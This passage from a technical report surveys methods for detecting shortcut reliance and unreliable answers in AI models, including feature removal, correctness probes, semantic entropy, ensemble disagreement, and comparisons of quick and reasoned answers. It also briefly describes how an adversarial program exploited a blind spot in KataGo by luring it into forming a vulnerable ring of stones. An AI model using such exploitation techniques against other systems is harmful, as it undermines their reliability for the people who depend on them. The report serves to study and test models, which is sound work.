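| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

All figures are for a balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. SHIFT came close to the classifier trained on balanced data without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. The version that used neurons did much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using the gender labels, which suggests that SHIFT did better because of the rewritten features.

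SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows the cue in advance, because a person can recognise an irrelevant feature when it appears in the list. This experiment doesn't fully test that, because the researchers had planted the cue themselves and so knew what to look for, unlike the unwarned participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. Gender is also easy to recognise in text, while a scanner's noise pattern would be harder to identify. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a cue could remain in that part.

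Later work turned SHIFT into a standard test of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, start with a biased classifier and remove a fixed number of the features most closely linked to the cue. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the calculation, the score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

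so that 1 means a full repair and 0 means none. On this scale, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. In the standard test, a widely used autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B scored only 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The figures aren't strictly comparable, because SHIFT drew its features from many places in the network and the standard test uses one layer. The standard test also picks the features with labels for the cue, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would have noticed them.

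Chanin found serious faults in the score. When he tested the same autoencoder with different random seeds, the score with 500 features varied so much that two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by 0.086 for the difference to be meaningful. At that setting, the score also fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known true features, better autoencoders scored worse when the test removed many features. He concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate autoencoders, but *Aligned Training* (2026), which appeared in the same month, cites higher scores on this test as evidence that its training method separates concepts better.

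These faults make it hard to choose an autoencoder, but they don't invalidate an audit of a single classifier, because the tester can check directly whether accuracy improves on the cases where the cue and the core feature conflict.

The tester should also remove features in groups, not just one at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, and none of the classifier's answers changed. Blurring the corresponding parts of the image had a much larger effect. The information was evidently spread over many features, so a model may still use a part of the image even if removing a single feature doesn't change its answer.

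Repeating the audit with a second autoencoder is also worthwhile, because the features depend on the random seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same image models, matched their features by direction, and compared the effects of removing each feature and its match. The effects were nearly the same for only 12% to 70% of the matched features, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. Two features that point in the same direction can respond to different parts of an image. If removing the "scanner mark" feature helps with one autoencoder but not with another, the difference comes from the autoencoders, and the tester still has to find out what the model relies on.

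## Reading uncertainty from activations and from disagreement between models

A tester can only remove a feature they already suspect. When nobody suspects a feature, the model's activations, its answers to a repeated question, or the answers of other models may still show that an answer is unfounded. These signs are most useful when the model's confidence contains no information. In the two-hospital example, the model that uses only the scanner mark gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

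### How to train a correctness probe

A correctness probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model will answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained one that works before the model has written anything:

1. Give the model many questions with known answers, and record one layer's activations at the end of each question.
2. Let the model answer, and label each question by whether the answer was right.
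3. Average the activations over the questions answered correctly, do the same for those answered incorrectly, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction w.
4. Score a new question by how far its activations h lie along w from the midpoint c of the two averages: score = (h − c) · w / |w|.
5. Test the score on questions about other subjects.

This score ranks questions but isn't a probability. Logistic regression, which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used instead, gives one:

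P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

Training chooses the weights θ and the constant b to fit the labels. Either kind of probe needs little labelled data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 labelled questions, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a poorly calibrated probe can still have a high AUROC.

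A probe can detect errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal, because activations may contain evidence that the model doesn't use in its answer. Suppose the mark-only model's activations encode whether the shadow on the lung agrees with the mark. At the training hospital, the model is right for 98.7% of patients when the two agree and 82.6% when they conflict, and a probe trained there learns these two probabilities. The probe detects the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for the model's confidence.

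At the new hospital, the probe's AUROC is still 0.80, but the model is now right for 80% of patients when shadow and mark agree and for only 20% when they conflict. The probe still ranks patients equally well by how likely the model is to be right, but its probabilities are no longer accurate. If the network never learned to detect the shadow, the probe can't detect the conflict.

### Do correctness probes transfer to other tasks?

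In an early test, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added an extra output to a model with 52 billion parameters and trained the whole model to predict, from a question alone, what share of its 30 sampled answers would be right. (A standard probe leaves the model unchanged.) After training on trivia only, the model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on Python programming, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on guessing a missing word.

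The probabilities were sometimes very inaccurate. On missing words, the model gave nearly every question a low probability of success, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Training on arithmetic, programming and missing words as well as trivia raised the AUROC on word problems from 0.624 to 0.752, even though the model still had not been trained on word problems.

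Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a probe on trivia and tested it on other data, using six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probe with the models' stated confidence and with a classifier that received only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
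|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good AUROC on familiar questions doesn't show that the probe has found anything about the model. The probe beat the text classifier on other factual questions, which is better evidence that it has. But the two classifiers differ in training method as well as input, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. None of the methods worked on the word problems.

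Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally not to or from biology or mathematics. The probes' directions were mostly close to perpendicular, and probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). Azizian and colleagues say the differences in direction cause the transfer failures, but a correlation can't establish that. Two probes in a space with 3,584 dimensions can also make similar predictions while pointing in rather different directions. The transfer tests are therefore more direct evidence of how well the probes generalize than the similarity of their directions is.

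Researchers disagree about whether training on several tasks solves the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it still did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on one set of questions about common misconceptions had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, and that joint training improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 42 and 33 points on two of the datasets. These findings are compatible, because a probe can improve greatly on near-chance performance and still do worse than one trained on the target task.

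Results also depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on Llama was more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome, by 18.9 points on its own dataset and 15.2 points on others. Transferred probes on Gemma and Qwen did worse than that baseline on average. Accuracy was measured at a fixed cut-off, so a probe whose scores have all shifted can lose accuracy even if it still ranks examples well.

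Probes for whether a statement is true, rather than whether the model's own answer will be right, also transfer only in some cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of factual truth in Llama-3.3-70B, but a probe trained on one type of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier, than probes trained on MMLU itself, so the training and test formats evidently don't always need to match.

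A probe that transfers successfully may still give wrong probabilities, as in the hospital example. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found this on a set of mathematics problems, where a probe's ranking carried over but its probability scale did not. A tester who wants probabilities from a probe therefore has to recalibrate it on labelled cases from the new source.

### When the probe learns a shortcut

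A correctness probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and gets 90 and 50 right. A probe that detects only the topic gives every history answer a 0.9 probability of being correct and every chemistry answer 0.5, which makes it perfectly calibrated on these questions.

The probe's AUROC is also respectable. The 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones form 8,400 pairs. In 90 × 50 = 4,500 of them, the right answer is about history and the wrong one about chemistry, and the probe ranks them correctly. In another 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 pairs, both answers are on the same topic, and the probe ranks them at chance. The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74, about what real probes achieve, although within each topic it is 0.5. A company could use such a probe to choose which questions to send to a person,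 but not to identify which chemistry answers are wrong.

**Text baselines.** To see how much the activations add, the tester can compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the question's words or length. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on words and 0.61 for question length. For the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length had a higher AUROC (0.73) than the probe (0.68). These models wrote out solutions, so the results are indirect evidence about fast judgements, although the probe used activations from before the solution.

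If the answers are free text, their length needs the same check. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors of false answers. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding three other features raised it only to 0.858. On targeted questions with short answers, length did no better than chance (0.449), so this shortcut matters less for fast judgements.

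**Held-out subjects.** The probe's training data should exclude whole topics or datasets, as in the transfer tests above. Splitting questions at random isn't enough, because the topic probe in the example would do just as well on new history and chemistry questions. Variants of the same question also have to stay on the same side of the split.

**Cases matched for difficulty.** A probe may detect only that a question is hard for everyone, and nothing specific to the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict either a problem's difficulty rating, based on students' results, or the model's own success rate. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for the difficulty rating and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. The probes for success still predicted the model's failures better than the difficulty ratings did, so they had learned more than how hard the problems were for people.

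Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty by comparing two models, A and B, trained on different text. They looked only at trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average predicted chance of success was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own successes and 0.409 on A's. Each model's predictions contained information specific to that model, but the gap was only 5 to 7 percentage points.

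A stricter control holds topic and difficulty constant by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that simple features of the visible text predicted correctness about as well as activations did across different questions, but that activations still contained a signal about which of two answers to the same question was right. If a model gives one fixed answer per question, no such pairs exist, so the tester has to match different questions, for instance by how many other models get them right.

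Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, applied several of these controls to a question closer to shortcuts, whether the model's confidence depends on an irrelevant detail. They wrote 155 families of four physics problems that differ only in such a detail, and used a computer algebra system to check that the detail couldn't affect the answer. In one family, an object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s, and the laboratory's floor area increases from 10 to 80 m² across the four problems. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right kinetic energy, 36 joules, every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds.

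A family counted as sensitive if this probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 families in the main test were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on Qwen's activations predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760 on families held out entirely from training. A classifier based on the words reached 0.651, and one based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words reached 0.727, which was not clearly worse than the probe.

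On 15 families written later, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.820, but it was only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so much of the probe's apparent success came from distinguishing between the types. Even the lower figures are uncertain because there were so few families.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling of free-text answers works only if differences in wording don't count. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023. The tester samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

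semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

where p(group) is the group's share of the samples. To decide whether two answers mean the same, a language inference model can check whether each one entails the other.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. If six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean Canberra, it is zero, even if they use five different wordings. An entropy over wordings would then be 1.61, making a reliable answer look doubtful. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes this insensitivity to wording as the main advantage over entropy computed from individual pieces of text, and notes that the method requires generating several answers and comparing their meanings.

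If a model chooses from a fixed list of options with different meanings, each option is already its own group, so semantic entropy gives no information beyond the option probabilities.

For free-text answers, Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the activations of one pass. The tester samples answers to a set of training questions, computes the entropy for each question, and uses it in place of a right-or-wrong label. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, or to sample answers to new questions once the probe is trained. According to Azizian and colleagues, such probes also depended less on the choice of layer when applied to new tasks. But they can at best detect variation in the answers, so they have the same weakness as semantic entropy.

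### Consistent and wrong

Like other methods based on repeated sampling, semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If all ten answers mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is zero. A model that always follows the same shortcut behaves this way, so neither sampling nor stated confidence would expose the mark-only model's errors at the new hospital.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often detection methods miss such errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. They tested four open models on trivia and school science. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and datasets for distinguishing errors from correct answers.

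| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, because when all samples agree on an error, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The probes detected many of the self-consistent errors, so the activations contained some evidence against the wrong answers, but the probes did worse on these errors than on others. In two model families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

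These errors don't necessarily come from shortcuts, since a model may have learned a wrong fact. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, therefore built the shortcut themselves. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. At ρ = 0, some methods detected false answers well. At ρ = 0.9, most of them, including a linear probe, no longer achieved reasonable precision.

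When ρ = 0.9, an answer based on the surname is right about 90% of the time for people the model has never encountered, so a confidence of 0.9 is calibrated. Nothing in the question shows which people are the exceptions. A detector could still register that the model has no memory of a person, but the surname makes the answer look familiar.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, including GPT-5. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the subjects of a question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Stated confidence and agreement among ten samples both rose with this overlap. That alone doesn't show a shortcut, because models may also know more about things that often appear together. Stronger evidence comes from the two open models they tested, where detectors performed barely above chance when the overlap was highest.

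### Disagreement between separately trained models

A second model may not share an error that the first model makes repeatedly, known as a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore gave the original model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the original model's activations. The AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Part of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When the original model was Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose by only one or two points with second models of 3 billion parameters, compared with four to five points with models of about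 70 billion.

Outsiders can also use probes when a model such as Jev returns only probabilities. Jev's hidden "uncertain" share is itself inferred from its answers, but outsiders can run the question and answer through an open model and probe that model instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on open models used this way to detect unsupported text. On a new dataset, the probes' AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, although the training data included summaries.

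The simplest comparison needs no probe. The tester trains several models on the same data from different random starting points, an approach called a deep ensemble, and measures how much their predictions differ:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

For a yes/no question, the entropy in bits of a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In the two-hospital example, suppose either that half of the models learn the shadow and half learn the mark, or that all of them learn the mark.

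| X-ray and models | Probabilities of disease | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and mark both indicate disease; half the models learned each | 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Only the shadow indicates disease; half the models learned each | 0.80 and 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Only the shadow indicates disease; all learned the mark | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

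With the mixed group, disagreement is high whenever shadow and mark conflict. They conflict for 23% of patients at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, so the hospital would see the rate of disagreement more than double without knowing any diagnoses. Averaging the predictions doesn't solve the problem, because when the features conflict, the average follows the more confident mark models and is therefore right for only half of the patients at the new hospital. If the conflicting cases are sent to a person instead, the remaining answers are right 80% of the time.

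If all the models learned the mark, they always agree at both hospitals, and at the new one they all give the same wrong answer for half of the patients.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, argue that shortcuts determine whether a group's ignorance appears as disagreement. They start from a dispute about what complete ignorance looks like. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might consider every degree of bias equally likely, or might be sure that it always lands on the same side but not know which. The formula gives about 0.28 bits in the first case and 1 bit, the maximum, in the second. Wimmer and colleagues think that both forms occur, and that the second, in which certainties conflict, arises when models learn shortcuts, because there may be many spurious relations between input and answer besides the one true relation.

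To test this, they trained ensembles of three small networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In some training sets, they coloured the images by class. They then showed the networks zeros, which belong to none of the classes. Without the colour cue, confidence and disagreement varied from image to image. When 95% or 100% of the training images had the cue, the networks gave nearly certain but conflicting answers on most of the zeros. A one-pixel colour cue had a weaker effect. When every training image had the pixel, the networks began to agree again later in training.

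The accuracy figures suggest that these networks disagreed for a different reason than the mixed group of hospital models. On uncoloured digits of the three classes, accuracy was 97% after training without the colour cue, 67% after training with it in 95% of images, and 41% after training with it in all images. Guessing would give 33%. In the last case, all three networks had probably learned the colour. They disagreed because the test images had no colour, and nothing in training had made them give the same answers without it. If the zeros had been red, like the digits 1–3 in training, the networks would probably have agreed on that class. A shared shortcut may therefore cause disagreement when the cue is missing and agreement when it is present but misleading.

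Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree because they rely on the same shortcut, and that ambiguous data can make models disagree even when none of them uses a shortcut. So disagreement is a reason to examine a case, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

Training an ensemble of large language models is too expensive for most testers, so they compare models from different developers instead. The errors of these models are not equally independent. In *HalluCXR*, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, and Qwen2-VL's correlation with each of the other models was at most 0.45. A tester can measure these correlations on a few hundred labelled cases and choose a second model whose errors overlap least with those of the first, provided that the second model is accurate enough for its disagreement to be informative.

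## Comparing the quick answer with a slower one

If a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, its quick answer can also differ from its slower one. A tester can compare the two without access to activations or a second model.

### How to run the comparison

The tester sends every question twice, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second. In one, the tester switches reasoning off and asks for only the answer. In the other, the model reasons first. Some models produce hidden reasoning by default, so the tester should check how much hidden text the provider reports. Jev has no slower mode, and comparing it with a different model that reasons would mix the effect of reasoning with differences in what the two models learned.

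The tester then sorts the questions by whether the two answers agree and scores each group against the known answers. Suppose the results for 1,000 questions are as follows.

| Quick and slow answers | Questions | Quick answer right | Slow answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Different | 200 | 50 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 830 |

Reasoning raises the model's accuracy by 6 points overall. It corrects 110 of the model's 230 quick errors but changes 50 right answers to wrong ones. On another 80 of the 230, about a third, the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

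An error that the slower answer corrects suggests a shortcut, because the question contained enough evidence for the right answer and the quick answer didn't reflect it. But the model may have needed more steps, as in a long multiplication, or its answers may vary from call to call. Repeating both requests measures that variation. To tell a shortcut from a lack of steps, the tester needs a suspected cue. If the cue points to the wrong answer in a fifth of the questions, and 90 of the 110 corrections fall on those questions, a shortcut is the likely explanation. If only about 22 do, as expected by chance, the cue probably didn't cause the errors.

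Agreement is weak evidence that the quick answer was sound, because the reasoning may only justify the answer the model would have given anyway.

### Puzzles with an attractive wrong answer

Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test to see whether people override a tempting first answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, after how many days was the cave half full? Many people answer 30, but the right answer is 59.

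For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new puzzles of this kind and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models. People solved 38% and gave the tempting wrong answer to 55%. The researchers also told one older model to use algebra, and told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

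| Model and instruction | Right | Tempting answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003, no instruction | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-4, no instruction | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-4, shortest answer only | 88% | 10% | 2% |

With reasoning, the older model abandoned the tempting answer in about half the cases, but it switched to another wrong answer more often than to the right one. ChatGPT-4 hardly needed the reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models had "well developed intuitions".

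Their own experiments show that such an intuition can be a shortcut. When they put two solved examples before each puzzle, the older model's accuracy on one type rose from 2% to 92%. In that type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the model could succeed by repeating a duration from the text. In the bat puzzles, where the colony doubles every day, it could succeed by subtracting one from the total number of days. That rule would give the wrong answer if the colony doubled every two days, because a cave that was full on day 60 would have been half full on day 58.

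Tests on newer models therefore alter familiar puzzles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

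Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. One hundred people showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Memory seems to be responsible for part of this. The researchers tested it by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue the text. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its altered version.

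Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they left most models on default settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off completely. They also had no condition with reasoning switched on, so their results don't show whether it would help. A few of the altered riddles are poor questions. For example, "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" has several reasonable answers. The researchers noticed this kind of problem and accepted any logically valid answer. They found the same pattern when they accepted only the intended one.

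Other work suggests that reasoning only partly helps with altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles and had eleven models reason before answering. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often reproducing the solution to the original. More structured instructions for reasoning improved the results but didn't close the gap. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows how this can happen. It framed simple counting questions like well-known paradoxes. In their written reasoning, the models named the paradox and then tried to apply its complicated solution, elaborating on the shortcut instead of correcting it.

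*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gives three requirements that testers can use when writing new puzzles. Each puzzle should have an obvious but wrong answer, have a single right answer that reflection can reach, and differ in substance from published puzzles. The last requirement is the hardest to check when a model's training data are secret.

### Surprising findings about public policy

Puzzles are artificial, so *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) uses published findings about real policies. Some match common expectations, such as that expanding the Medicaid health programme increases the use of health care. Others contradict them, such as that lateness increased when daycare centres introduced fines for parents who came late.

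The test has 40 cases, which He classified as obvious (13), ambiguous (6) or counter-intuitive (21). Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered each case ten times under each of five prompts, making 8,000 trials. In 26 cases the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. The other 14 were yes/no questions. Always answering "no" would get at least 13 of them right, so the models' 98.7% accuracy on these means little.

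On the 26 harder cases, asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy from 72% to 93.1%. Accuracy rose by 26.7 points on obvious findings and by 13.8 points, from 70% to 83.8%, on counter-intuitive ones. In a regression, the prompt multiplied the odds of a right answer by 17.3 on obvious cases and by about 4.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He interprets this to mean that reasoning only partly overcomes a wrong first intuition.

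The quick answers don't fit this interpretation well. If intuition had determined them, the models should have done much worse on counter-intuitive findings. But under the plain prompt, they got 70% of those right, and the published averages imply about 73% for the rest. The plain prompt also didn't forbid reasoning, so some of these answers may not have been quick.

The difference after reasoning may come from just two of the eight harder cases that were counter-intuitive. Over all prompts, the models were right 39% of the time about one, the daycare fines, and 38% about the other, the effect of laws that let people carry concealed handguns. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the cases that weren't counter-intuitive works out at about 97%. If the models did equally well on the other six counter-intuitive cases, they would have to average about 44% on these two to produce the 83.8%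 for all eight, which is plausible. Researchers still debate the handgun finding, as He acknowledges.

The regression allows cases to differ in difficulty but not in how much a prompt helps them. It therefore overcounts the evidence from repeated answers to the same few cases, which makes its p-value (below 0.001) too low. The three people who checked the labels also had only fair agreement on which findings are counter-intuitive (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

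The errors were stable across repeated answers. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive cases from 69% to only 71.9%. Repeating the question would not have revealed most of these mistakes to a user.

### Predicting which training recipe will win

Some judgements barely change when a model reasons for longer. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the outcome of machine learning experiments. Each of the 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three ways of training a small network on it, including the code. The researchers ran each training method with ten random seeds and kept a question only if every run of the winning method beat every run of the other two.

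GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 76.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 5 on 76.0%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The best of ten human researchers scored 66% on a subset of 50 questions. Jev scored 56.8% on the full set.

To test the effect of reasoning, Ren and colleagues gave several models the same 50 questions at reasoning settings from none to maximum. (Claude Opus 5 had no true "none" setting, so its results start at "low".) Accuracy did not consistently improve beyond the first few hundred words of output. With 50 questions, a difference of 7 points could easily be chance, so the accuracies alone can't rule out a modest benefit. But the models rarely changed their answers, and longer reasoning mostly added detail about the same preference. Giving the models ten solved examples didn't reliably help either. Of four models, one improved by 3 points, one stayed the same, and the other two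 fell by 2 and 4 points.

The researchers then checked whether simple rules could do as well. A logistic regression on 87 features of the question, such as the learning rate, scored 74.2% after training on other questions from the same generator. A small decision tree scored 61.8%. As Ren and colleagues say, neither matched the leading language models, but the regression was only 11 questions out of 500 behind the best one. A separate set of analytical rules scored 78.2%, more than any language model. The researchers developed those rules on this benchmark and haven't tested a final version on new questions, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

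A version of the paired edit shows that the models' predictions made little use of the dataset. Ren and colleagues built pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets, chosen so that the best recipe changed. A model that ignores the dataset can get at most one question in each pair right, or 50% overall. On 52 of these pairs, four models scored 46% to 50% and changed their answer on 6% to 23% of the pairs. When the same recipe won on both datasets, the models were right 81% to 95% of the time.

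More reasoning barely changed this. On a later set of 25 pairs, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 44% at the lowest setting to 52% at the highest, a difference of four questions. Even at the highest setting, it picked the same recipe for both datasets in 84% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in all of them. Pairs in which the dataset decides the winner are rare, so a model that ignores the dataset loses little accuracy on ordinary questions. A tester who compared only quick and slow answers would see that they agree and miss the problem.

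### Board games with and without search

Board games allow a cleaner comparison. A program can play the move its network rates highest, or it can use the same network to search, trying out sequences of moves before choosing. Game results show which method works better.

The quick judgement alone can be very strong. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), a report on an open System One model, cites chess as an example of how training can build useful structure into a network. The work it cites, by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate the possible moves in positions from 10 million games, and trained a network to predict the evaluations. Without any search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. The network learned its quick judgement from labels produced by a slow process. Ding and colleagues used a similar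 idea for part of their training, labelling possible actions with the outcomes of carrying them out.

Search still adds a great deal of playing strength. In 2017, DeepMind reported that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. On this scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss.

But search didn't protect strong Go programs from a flaw in the network's judgement. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program didn't play well by normal standards. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack won more than 97% of games even when KataGo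 used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Search failed because it relies on the network. It looks only a limited number of moves ahead, then uses the network to evaluate the resulting position. The network also guides which moves the search tries. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search does too, until the capture is close enough to find. Searching more finds the capture from further away, but takes increasing amounts of computation.

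Attempts to fix the flaw have had limited success. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on such positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the same ring. Ordinary games would not have revealed the flaw, because strong opponents rarely create such positions.

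### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration, partly because they measure confidence in different ways. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the stated confidence of six models trained for long reasoning with that of ordinary models built on the same base. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for a reasoning model from the same family, although their accuracy was nearly the same (71.8% and 72.7%).

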